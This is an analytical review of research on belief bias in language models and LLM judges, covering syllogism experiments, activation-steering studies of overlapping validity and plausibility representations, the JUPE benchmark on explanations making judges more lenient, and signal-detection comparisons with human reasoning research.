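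Every model judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief agreed. The models mainly tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the logic was valid, as the students in 1983 had done. Logic affected some models' answers more than others'. Chinchilla and the medium-sized version of PaLM 2 relied mainly on whether the conclusion was believable, while GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted many invalid ones.

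The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The question is which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. People find this difficult but do better with some familiar rules, such as a minimum drinking age. All five models also did better with realistic rules, although for two the advantage fell just short of statistical significance. The models generally outperformed people and made different mistakes, so they weren't simply reproducing human answers.

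Plausibility mattered less where the logic was easy, but it seems to have had some influence even when it didn't change the answer. Lampinen and colleagues measured how much more probable a model's chosen answer was than the runner-up. On both the easy problems and the syllogisms, this gap was generally smaller when the conclusion contradicted common beliefs. This is what we would expect if plausibility affects a model's verdict directly, rather than only when the model can't work out the logic.

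A study of newer models also reports widespread belief bias, but its measure can mistake a tendency to reject arguments for belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. It measured bias as a model's accuracy where logic and belief agree minus its accuracy where they conflict. The difference was positive for 12 models and averaged 10.8 percentage points. However, half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the study groups their conclusions with the unbelievable ones. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" arguments are invalid and 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones are valid. A judge that called every argument incorrect would therefore get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, and would appear to have a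 belief bias of 52 points.

Llama 3.2 3B had the largest bias, at 46.9 points, but it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so most of its apparent bias could come from rejecting nearly everything. Gemma 3 27B accepted arguments too readily, which may also have affected its bias of −13.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is better evidence, because it accepted about as many arguments as it should have and was still 12.5 points less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. The four most accurate models all had a bias below two points, so strong models can largely avoid the effect, at least on simple syllogisms.

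### Putting a number on the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a measure without this problem. They built 1,280 syllogisms by filling the 64 possible combinations of premises with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions are true and half are false. Ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families classified each syllogism as valid or invalid.

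Their content effect compares valid arguments only with other valid arguments, and invalid only with invalid. If A is the model's accuracy on a group of arguments, then:

CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning, its accuracies on the four groups, in the order of the formula, were 100%, 60.92%, 98.04% and 67.50%. This gives:

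CE = ½ [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ [0.3908 + 0.3054] = 0.348

A judge that always gave the same verdict would have a CE of 0, because plausibility would make no difference to its accuracy.

All ten models had a positive content effect when they answered directly, ranging from 0.063 to 0.418. In nine of them, plausibility affected acceptance of valid arguments more than invalid ones, and in the tenth the two effects were about equal. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 29% of those with an implausible one. It also accepted 19% of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and 7% of those with implausible ones. Among the students in the 1983 study, plausibility had a larger effect on invalid arguments.

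The larger effect was that these models rejected correct arguments because the conclusions looked wrong. Most worries about plausibility in judges concern the opposite error, accepting wrong answers because they look right.

### Finding validity and plausibility inside a model

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For instance, moving the point in one direction makes the model treat a request as more harmful.

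Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to validity. They recorded the activations at the last token before the model's answer, averaged them separately for the arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, and subtracted the "invalid" average from the "valid" one. The result is called a difference-in-means vector. To find a similar vector for plausibility, they gave the model 1,056 conclusions without premises, asked whether each was true, and used the same method.

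A vector like this might accompany the verdict without affecting it, so they tested whether it could change the verdict. When the model was going to answer "invalid", they added the validity vector to its activations at one layer, and when it was going to answer "valid", they subtracted it. Steering power, the proportion of answers that flipped, was close to 0 in the early layers, but in some of the late layers nearly every answer flipped. The plausibility vector had the same effect on answers about whether a statement was true.

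They then compared the directions of the two vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the layers where steering worked well, the validity and plausibility vectors had an average similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models the team examined most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B.

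Two vectors might be similar just because both come from questions with two possible answers, or because the prompts share vocabulary. The team therefore made two control vectors. One came from asking whether a term is broader or narrower than another, using the same animals, plants and vehicles as the syllogisms. The other came from asking whether a request is harmful. The control vectors' similarities with the validity vector were all between −0.17 and 0.13, so validity and plausibility have something specific in common.

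The model's representations of plausibility and correctness are still far from identical. A cosine similarity of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. If the model had a single concept for both, the angle would be close to zero and its CE close to 1. "Overlap" is therefore a better description than "confusion", even if the overlap is large enough to cause many errors.

Bertolazzi and colleagues next used each vector on the other task. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector while the model judged validity flipped its verdicts, and the validity vector likewise flipped answers about truth. In nine of the ten models, cross-task steering power exceeded 0.75 in at least one layer, and in Qwen3-4B it reached about 0.5. So something in the plausibility vector can change a validity verdict. This isn't entirely separate evidence, though, because if two vectors overlap, adding one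 also moves the activations some way along the other.

If the overlap causes the bias, models with more overlap should have larger content effects (CE). To test this, the team ran each model with three prompt wordings, both with and without written reasoning, which gave 57 usable combinations. They fitted a regression of CE on similarity and prompting style, with a separate baseline for each model. The coefficient for similarity was β = 0.557 (p = 0.017), so a combination with 0.1 more similarity had a CE about 0.056 higher on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.100 to 1.014, so the true relationship could be much weaker or much stronger. The 57 combinations also come from only ten models, several of them closely related.

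### Steering a model away from plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias directly. They averaged all the activations from the validity task, whatever the verdict, and subtracted the corresponding average for the plausibility task. The resulting vector points from "judging whether a statement is true" towards "judging whether an argument is valid". They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the activations while the model judged syllogisms.

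In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered CE from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy hardly changed, going from 81.62% to 82.21%. The formula for CE explains how both can be true. The original accuracy is the plain average over the four groups of arguments, so adding half of CE to it gives the average for the two groups in which validity and plausibility agree, and subtracting half gives the average for the two in which they conflict. If the steered accuracy is the same kind of average, the results are approximately:

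| Qwen2.5-32B, without reasoning | Validity and plausibility agree | Validity and plausibility conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 64% |
| Steered | 86% | 79% |

Steering removed many of the errors that plausibility caused when it conflicted with validity, but also much of the accuracy it added when the two agreed. The model's errors were more evenly spread, but it was no better at judging logic overall. This supports the claim that plausibility was affecting the verdicts, and suggests that some of the model's high accuracy on the agreeing arguments had come from plausibility.

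For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports that CE fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. That would be a much better result, but the paper's main results table also gives 96.70% for the same model with written reasoning and no steering. The matching figures may be a copying error. The appendix gives 98.47% for the reasoning condition, so at least one number is wrong. Until someone clears this up, it's safer to rely on the Qwen2.5-32B result.

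The researchers also chose the layer for each model by its effect on accuracy and CE, the same measures they then reported. Trying dozens of layers and picking the best will make any intervention look somewhat better than it is, though probably not enough to explain a fall from 0.348 to 0.072.

Separate experiments by Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, give partial support. The researchers built about 16,000 syllogisms and tested eight smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to read validity and plausibility from the activations and found both most readable in the same region, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This is consistent with a shared representation, but two unrelated concepts can also be readable at the same layer.

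Their steering vector points from activations that led to content-influenced mistakes towards activations that led to correct verdicts. Adding a fixed amount of it lowered the content effect in Gemma 2 9B from 8.5 to 1.9 percentage points and slightly reduced accuracy. But it gave no improvement in Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Valentino and colleagues then chose the steering direction separately for each argument. They compared the argument's activations with stored activations from arguments of known validity, and steered according to whether the most similar ones were valid or invalid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points. The activations must therefore have contained information about validity that the models weren't using in their verdicts, so a model biased by plausibility may have represented the logic better than its answers suggest.

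The two studies also found very different amounts of bias in the same model. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured a CE of 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B, the highest of their ten models, while Valentino and colleagues measured only 5.4 percentage points (about 0.05) with their own syllogisms and prompts. The gap is large even if the two teams calculated the effect slightly differently, so a CE measured on one set of syllogisms shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

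Small test sets can add to the problem. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a research competition on syllogisms, cautions that the competition's data and measures may not reliably separate a real content effect from noise. This matters mainly for effects near zero. Judging by their reported percentages, Bertolazzi and colleagues used groups of 75 to 120 arguments, which is enough to establish an effect of 0.348 but not to tell 0.01 from 0.03.

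### Other explanations for the overlap

The overlap between the validity and plausibility vectors might partly reflect a general tendency to approve, rather than a link between logic and plausibility. "Valid" and "true" are both forms of approval, and the vectors come from activations just before the model answers. They also work best in the late layers, where the model is close to choosing its words. The controls don't rule this explanation out. "Harmless" is also a favourable word, which counts against the most general version of it, but neither control involves judging whether something is correct. A better control would be a question about correctness that has little to do with plausibility, such as whether a number is prime. If its vector overlapped with the validity vector as much as the plausibility vector does, the case for a special link with plausibility would be considerably weaker.

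A general tendency to approve wouldn't explain the regression as easily, since there is no obvious reason for it to produce larger content effects in some models than in others. But the regression is itself hard to interpret, because Bertolazzi and colleagues defined the validity vector by the model's own verdicts to capture what the model believed. In a biased model, those verdicts already depend on plausibility. Their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-32B imply that about 67% of the test arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages would therefore partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two concepts separately. A larger content effect would then cause greater similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors, rather than result from it.

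However, this can't account for most of the similarity. When the models reasoned in writing before they answered, their verdicts depended much less on plausibility, but the similarity of the vectors was not significantly different (p = 0.625).

That result is also the main problem for the view that the overlap causes the bias. If the vectors overlap as much when a model is nearly unbiased, the overlap alone can't produce biased verdicts. Something else must determine how much the overlap affects them.

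One possible answer is the strength of the model's evidence about validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-32B and found that when the model answered directly, many points lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". After written reasoning, the groups were further apart and few points were near the boundary. A small effect of plausibility could therefore change a direct answer but would rarely change one given after reasoning. This would also explain why Lampinen and colleagues found that plausibility had little effect on accuracy in their easiest problems. It is only a guess, because Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the activations at a single point just before the answer and not during the reasoning.

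A different mechanism may also be involved. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), another entry in the competition, summarises work on the parts of a model that carry out syllogistic reasoning. In that work, belief bias came from additional attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, and it contaminated the result of the reasoning. On this account, a model could represent validity and plausibility quite separately, and one could still interfere with the other. Developers might then be able to block the interference without changing how the model represents either concept.

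### From syllogisms to judges

Syllogisms are a narrow task, and most judges are never given one. The behavioural evidence is somewhat broader, since Lampinen and colleagues also found content effects in the card task. Valentino and colleagues found that their steering vectors carried over to other reasoning tasks to some extent, which varied between models. But nobody in these studies looked for overlapping vectors in a judge marking an essay, a program or a mathematical solution.

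A bigger obstacle is that "plausible" means something different in the vector experiments. There it means true, and the model has to judge whether an argument is valid. A judge that marks answers to factual or mathematical questions has to decide whether they are true. If it accepts the wrong answer to the noisy channel problem, it has probably done so because the working looked right, and an overlap between "valid" and "true" doesn't explain that error.

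The experiments would apply to such cases if models also had overlapping representations of "true" and "sounds right". This seems likely, because models learn what is true largely from what people write, and the probabilities that Kauf and colleagues measured vary with both plausibility and familiar wording. A direct test would compare the vector that separates correct from incorrect solutions with the one that separates convincing from unconvincing solutions, using problems where some convincing solutions are wrong or some correct ones are unconvincing.

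The cause of the overlap is also unclear. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models see too few valid arguments with false premises in training. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy the biased reasoning of the people who wrote the text, or may develop the same bias independently because believable statements are more common and giving them higher probability improves prediction. Removing badly reasoned text from the training data should help if models copy people's mistakes. But if the bias comes from believable statements being more common, even perfectly reasoned training data would produce it unless it included plenty of valid arguments with absurd conclusions.

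No one has yet tested this by training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text. The closest evidence comes from an earlier study by Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, who gave models extra training on syllogisms made of invented words, where believability can't help. Valentino and colleagues report that this kind of training improved accuracy but didn't fully remove the content effect. So training data can change how well a model judges logic, but this doesn't show where the bias came from.

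## The view that judges do check, but accept too readily when given an explanation

On this view, judges do check whether an answer is right, but they accept it on less evidence when it comes with an explanation. A judge that accepts more wrong answers may therefore only have become more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

The difference affects how the problem can be fixed. A developer can often make a lenient judge stricter, for instance by changing its instructions. But if the judge can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a stricter standard only makes it reject more of both.

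Cai and colleagues give the most detailed argument that explanations make judges lenient. They call the effect plausibility capture and measure it with the JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) benchmark.

### One answer, with and without an explanation

JUPE has 250 questions about images, of which 180 form the main set. They cover medical images, charts, and pictures with questions that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini supplied the answers, some correct and some wrong. The judge sees the image, the question and the answer, and chooses one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Either "incorrect" label counts as a rejection.

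GPT-5.4 mini also wrote three kinds of supporting explanation, each 80 to 100 words long. For the plain kind, it received the answer and had to justify it. The chain of thought (CoT) kind is the reasoning it wrote while working out its answer. For the persuasive kind, it rewrote that reasoning with one of 41 techniques, such as threats, compliments or expert endorsement.

In one example, the question is which country on a chart has the second-lowest GDP per capita in the final year. The plain explanation for the answer "Ethiopia" describes Pakistan's line ending lowest and Ethiopia's just above it. Of the two controls, the empty text refers to key visual elements without naming any, and the mismatched reasoning here is about disease in Tajikistan.

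### Separating ability from readiness to accept

The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR. If both fall, the judge has become more lenient, but it's hard to see from the two percentages alone whether it has also become worse at telling right from wrong.

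Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this kind of problem, turns the two rates into one measure of ability and one of readiness. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, which can be weak or strong. Correct answers give a stronger impression on average, but there is some overlap, so the judge needs a threshold and accepts whatever exceeds it. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, then:

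d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The judge is neutral when c is 0 and accepts readily when c is negative.

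Qwen3-VL-8B shows how this works. Without explanations, it rejected 40.6% of the wrong answers and 20.7% of the correct ones:

d′ = −0.238 − (−0.817) = 0.58

c = ½[−0.238 + (−0.817)] = −0.53

With plain explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers and 4.8% of the correct ones:

d′ = −0.927 − (−1.665) = 0.74

c = ½[−0.927 + (−1.665)] = −1.30

The judge now accepted more than four in five of the wrong answers, yet its d′ had risen slightly. By this measure, it could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, which was not very well, but it had become much more willing to accept. Its accuracy still fell by about five points, because a judge with a threshold so far from neutral can't make full use of its ability to tell them apart.

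### What explanations did to the 14 judges

Averaged over all the judges, the results on the main set follow the same pattern:

| Text shown with the answer | CRR (%) | IRR (%) | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 | | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7 | 12.6 | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9 | 12.6 | −0.39 | +0.06 |
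| Empty text (control) | 45.5 | 25.1 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Reasoning about another question (control) | 74.5 | 54.0 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

CRR fell by 12.7 percentage points with plain explanations, 13.8 with chains of thought and 12.5 with persuasion. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy even rose, although it rejected fewer wrong answers.

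Judges also changed verdicts they had been confident in. When a supporting explanation was added to wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36% to 39% of them and labelled 23% "definitely correct". Some of these reversals occurred because judges don't always repeat their own verdicts, but with the empty text they accepted only 10% of these answers.

Persuasion lowered CRR no more than an ordinary explanation did. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with how far CRR fell. In the versions written with access to the image, threats, which contained the most rhetoric, lowered CRR by 15.2 points, and dense information, which contained the least, lowered it by 14.4. The judges seem to respond to reasons for the answer more than to pressure. This is worrying because developers can't treat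 the problem as limited to unusually manipulative outputs.

Developers often give a judge the reasoning and the answer together in a single response, and the effect may be larger in this format. Cai and colleagues tested the format with six open models, scoring the four labels from 0 to 1. Explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with about 0.14 when the judge saw the answer and the explanation in separate fields. The ratings of correct answers also rose more in the combined format.

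### What the controls show

The empty text made judges slightly stricter, so length and a confident tone can't explain much of the effect. The explanation's claims about the answer must matter.

The mismatched reasoning changed verdicts far more than the supporting explanations did. All 14 judges became stricter, and on average they rejected 54% of the correct answers, more than twice as many as without any text, even though the answers hadn't changed and the images still supported them. So judges do process explanations and detect when they don't fit, but they count the mismatch against the answer.

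There is also good evidence that judges use the image. Cai and colleagues replaced every image with a blank one for 11 of the judges, and d′ fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and explanation condition. Without an explanation, these judges rejected 42.6% of wrong answers and 25.9% of correct ones with the real image, a gap of about 17 points. The gap fell to less than six points when the image was blank.

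Explanations still had a large effect when the images were blank. Plain explanations lowered CRR from 59.9% to 37.1% and IRR from 54.3% to 29.6%. The judges couldn't verify claims about a blank picture, so the sensible response would have been to reject or to say that they couldn't tell. The four labels didn't let them say that they couldn't tell, but the judges became much more willing to accept when given explanations they couldn't check.

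### Easy questions, and two judges that resisted

A judge might accept an explanation because it doesn't know the answer. To test this, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write a deliberately wrong answer to each of 70 easy questions. The judges could answer 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers without explanations and 77% with persuasive explanations, and the rate fell for 11 of the 14 judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points.

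Simple ignorance doesn't easily explain this. But the effect is about half as large as on the main set, which suggests that knowing the answer gives some protection. The result also doesn't show that the judges kept their ability and only became more lenient, because all the proposed answers to the easy questions were wrong. That leaves no IRR, which is needed to calculate d′ and c.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of two judges that didn't become more lenient on the main set. It rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. Its criterion rose by 0.11 to 0.12 with every supporting explanation and also with the empty text, so it seems to have been reacting to extra text of any kind. The mismatched reasoning also affected it less than it affected any other judge. Slightly more reasoning might have contributed to its resistance, because its lowest available reasoning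 level was "low", while the other Gemini models had a "minimal" setting.

GPT-5.6 Luna is a less convincing exception. Without explanations, it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rejecting 28.1% of wrong answers and 22.6% of correct ones. With plain explanations, its d′ rose by 0.50, more than any other judge's. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the empty text, which contains no information about the answer, so some of the improvement may be chance. In a later test on different images, Luna did become more lenient.

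### How far the JUPE result can be trusted

The questions were hard for the judges, who answered only 52% of the main set correctly themselves and missed more than half of the wrong answers before seeing any explanation. Their average d′ without explanations, calculated from the published rates, was about 0.61. A judge with this d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would be right about 62% of the time.

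The judges had little ability to begin with, so it could not fall far. The 95% confidence interval for the average change in d′ with plain explanations runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which includes both a loss of a quarter of that ability and a gain of two fifths. The shift in the criterion is much better established, with an interval from −0.50 to −0.29.

Another problem with d′ on the main set is that the correct and wrong answers belong to different questions. The wrong ones come from questions that GPT-5.4 mini couldn't answer, which may also be harder for the judges.

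A second set of images addresses both problems. It has 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and Grok 4.6 wrote the explanations. The 12 judges tested on it rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers without explanations, so they were able to do the task. With plain explanations they rejected 57.5%, and their IRR fell from 13.7% to 4.0%. Using these averages in the formulas, c falls from about −0.24 to −0.78 and d′ rises slightly, from about 1.71 to 1.94. These values are approximate, since averaging rates over judges isn't the same as averaging d′, but they are the best support for the claim that explanations can make a competent judge more lenient without making it less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

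In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini produced the answers, wrote the explanations and served as one of the judges. It judged its own answers very poorly, accepting 82% of the wrong ones even without an explanation. But its participation can't explain the general result. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote new plain explanations for the same answers, CRR fell by 12.4 points instead of 12.7, and mostly for the same judges. In a smaller test where Gemini 3 Flash supplied both the answers and the reasoning, the average CRR of eight judges fell from 42.2% to 29.5%.

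Some of the labels are probably wrong too. Four people checked a sample of the questions and judged the official answer correct in 93% of the 59 that made sense. Wrong labels make judges look less able than they are, but don't explain why verdicts changed, because each answer had the same label with and without its explanation.

### Long reasoning chains shown to the judge

The explanations in JUPE are short paragraphs, but many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, including tentative ideas, doubts and self-corrections. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when it is shown this reasoning.

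Tu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of four collections, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. A generator model answered each question, and the judge then saw the answer either alone or with the full chain of reasoning. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning of its own. Of the ten judges, Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong and the other seven as weak, partly because the strong judges answer more questions correctly themselves.

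In one example, Qwen3-8B has to identify the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". It first places the song on the wrong album, then suggests that the girl might be a fan, and finally settles on Amanda Kessel. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. Each step sounds reasonable given the one before, even though the model is plainly guessing.

Tu and colleagues report errors as a share of all answers, so a judge's rates depend on how many answers were correct. Dividing by the number of wrong or correct answers gives the CRR and IRR, and from these d′ and c. The table does this for four judges on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Each cell gives the value without and then with the chain:

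| Source of answer and chain | Judge | CRR (%) | IRR (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50 → 14 | 16 → 4 | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 70 → 71 | 11 → 17 | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55 → 77 | 9 → 25 | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 → 92 | 9 → 44 | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 77 → 9 | 26 → 2 | 1.39 → 0.79 | +0.05 → −1.72 |
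| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83 → 13 | 6 → 3 | 2.50 → 0.68 | −0.30 → −1.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82 → 6 | 22 → 2 | 1.71 → 0.59 | +0.07 → −1.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 → 37 | 8 → 22 | 2.59 → 0.42 | −0.10 → −0.55 |

The upper half of the table mostly fits a shifting criterion. The chains from Qwen3-8B made Qwen3-8B far more lenient as a judge, but made Claude and DeepSeek stricter. The changes in d′ are small enough to be due to chance, since only 116 of the answers were correct.

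Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as using the chains to find errors they had overlooked, and note that Claude's agreement with the true labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But the share of correct answers that Claude rejected also rose, from 9% to 44%. These figures don't show that the chain helped Claude tell right from wrong, because more than three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, and a judge could improve its score a lot by rejecting more of everything.

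The opposite happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The generator got 94% of them right. When Qwen3-8B saw the chains, it accepted 99% of the answers and its agreement with the true labels rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%.

The lower half of the table is much harder to reconcile with this account. When the answers and chains came from DeepSeek-V3.1, showing the chains lowered d′ for all six judges that Tu and colleagues tested. Claude's fell from 2.59 to 0.42, which is close to guessing. Without the chains, Claude rejected 88% of the wrong answers and only 8% of the correct ones. With them, it rejected more of the correct answers, whereas a judge that had only become more lenient would have rejected fewer.

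Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well organised even when they lead to a wrong answer. That would explain why judges became more lenient. It could also explain why they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, if the chains for both were about equally convincing. It's less clear why the same thing didn't happen in JUPE. One guess is that judges of image questions can still check the image, while judges of factual questions can only compare the chain with what they learned in training. Another is that length matters, since the chains are longer than JUPE's explanations. JUPE's test with blank images doesn't settle the first guess, because without the image the judges could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even before they saw an explanation.

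Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of each chain, for instance that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. Of the answers being judged, 44.8% were correct. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% with the original chains to 18.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, so it rejected almost every correct answer. Putting the same sentences at the end of the chain had a smaller effect on nearly all the judges.

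Tu and colleagues conclude that judges rely on fluency. The inserted sentences are fluent on their own, so "coherence" might be a better word. JUPE's mismatched reasoning had a very similar effect. In both cases, judges mark an answer down when something is wrong with the text around it, whether or not the answer is correct.

### A lower bar or a stronger impression

Cai and colleagues describe explanations as lowering the judge's bar for acceptance, but their measurements fit another description equally well. Suppose the bar stays where it is, and an explanation makes every answer, right or wrong, seem more correct by 0.4 standard deviations. The judge rejects the same share of wrong answers, and the same share of correct ones, as it would if the bar had dropped by 0.4. In both cases c falls by 0.4 and d′ stays the same.

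A fall in c is therefore not evidence against the view that judges confuse plausible with correct. We would expect the results in JUPE if a judge treats plausibility as a sign of correctness and an explanation adds about as much plausibility to wrong answers as to right ones. Similarly, in the steering experiments with syllogisms, adding a plausibility vector to the model's activations pushed its verdicts towards "valid".

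The controls favour the stronger-impression account. If judges lowered their bar because an explanation was present, they should also have lowered it for the empty text. Instead, their verdicts depended on whether the text supported the particular answer, as they normally would with evidence. It might be reasonable to treat a person's explanation as evidence, because someone who can give good reasons for an answer is more likely to be right. But a language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, and JUPE's plain explanations came from a model told to defend whatever answer it received, so the existence of a supporting argument was no evidence that the answer was correct.

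An experiment could separate the two descriptions by showing a judge two answers to the same question, with an explanation for only one, and making it choose. The judge should choose the explained answer more often if the explanation makes that answer seem more correct, but not if it only lowers the judge's bar for accepting any answer. Both studies had judges assess one answer at a time, so they don't include this comparison.

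There is still disagreement about d′, which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones. If an explanation only makes judges more willing to accept an answer, d′ should stay the same. It stays roughly the same for short explanations of image questions, but not for DeepSeek's reasoning chains.

### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have had the same debate about belief bias. In *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued that believable conclusions make people more willing to say "valid" without affecting how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

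At first sight the experiments of Evans, Barston and Pollard contradict this. In 1983 their students were better at logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, and the difference shows up in d′ as well. The table gives values calculated from the published acceptance rates, treating a "valid" verdict as acceptance. It also includes Qwen3-14B, calculated in the same way from the accuracies that Bertolazzi and colleagues report for the model without written reasoning:

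| | Believable: d′ | Believable: c | Unbelievable: d′ | Unbelievable: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, experiment 1 | 0.00 | −1.41 | 1.30 | +0.75 |
| Students, experiment 2 | 0.67 | −0.75 | 1.43 | +0.41 |
| Students, experiment 3 | 0.90 | −0.89 | 1.63 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.26 | −0.30 | 2.17 | +0.81 |

Dube and colleagues objected to how psychologists had measured accuracy. The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of validity vary equally for valid and invalid arguments. If they vary more for valid ones, d′ comes out higher whenever people apply a stricter standard, even if their ability hasn't changed. People are stricter about unbelievable conclusions, so this alone could make them look more logical when judging those conclusions. The older method of comparing differences between acceptance rates has a similar problem, because it depends on an assumption about how the rates change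 as people become stricter.

Two acceptance rates per condition can't show which assumption is right. Dube and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each verdict. Confidence ratings show how many valid and invalid arguments a person would accept at several levels of strictness, which can be plotted as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The older measure requires the ROCs to be straight lines, but they weren't. In a model that fitted them better, belief affected only how readily people accepted arguments.

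Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the way people use a confidence scale can change the curve's shape, so the shape doesn't rule out the older models, in which belief also affects the reasoning. Dube and colleagues defended their conclusion in the same journal that year. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014) later tried to remove the influence of people's readiness to accept a conclusion by showing them two syllogisms and asking which was valid. They found no effect of belief when people could see both arguments at once, but when only one set of premises was visible at a time, people were more accurate with unbelievable conclusions, as the older theories had predicted. The dispute remains unresolved, and the answer may depend on how the task presents the arguments.

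Qwen3-14B's results don't fully fit either side's account. Its criterion rises by about 1.1 when the conclusion is unbelievable, much as the students' did, so a large part of its bias is a difference in how readily it accepts conclusions. But the model is better at telling valid from invalid arguments (its d′ is higher) when the conclusion is believable, whereas the students were better when it was unbelievable.

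Unequal variation could also explain this without any change in ability, but only if the model's impressions of validity varied about three times as much for invalid arguments as for valid ones. That difference would be extreme, and in the opposite direction to the one Dube and colleagues proposed for people. It seems more likely that believability affected both the model's readiness to accept arguments and its ability to recognise valid ones.

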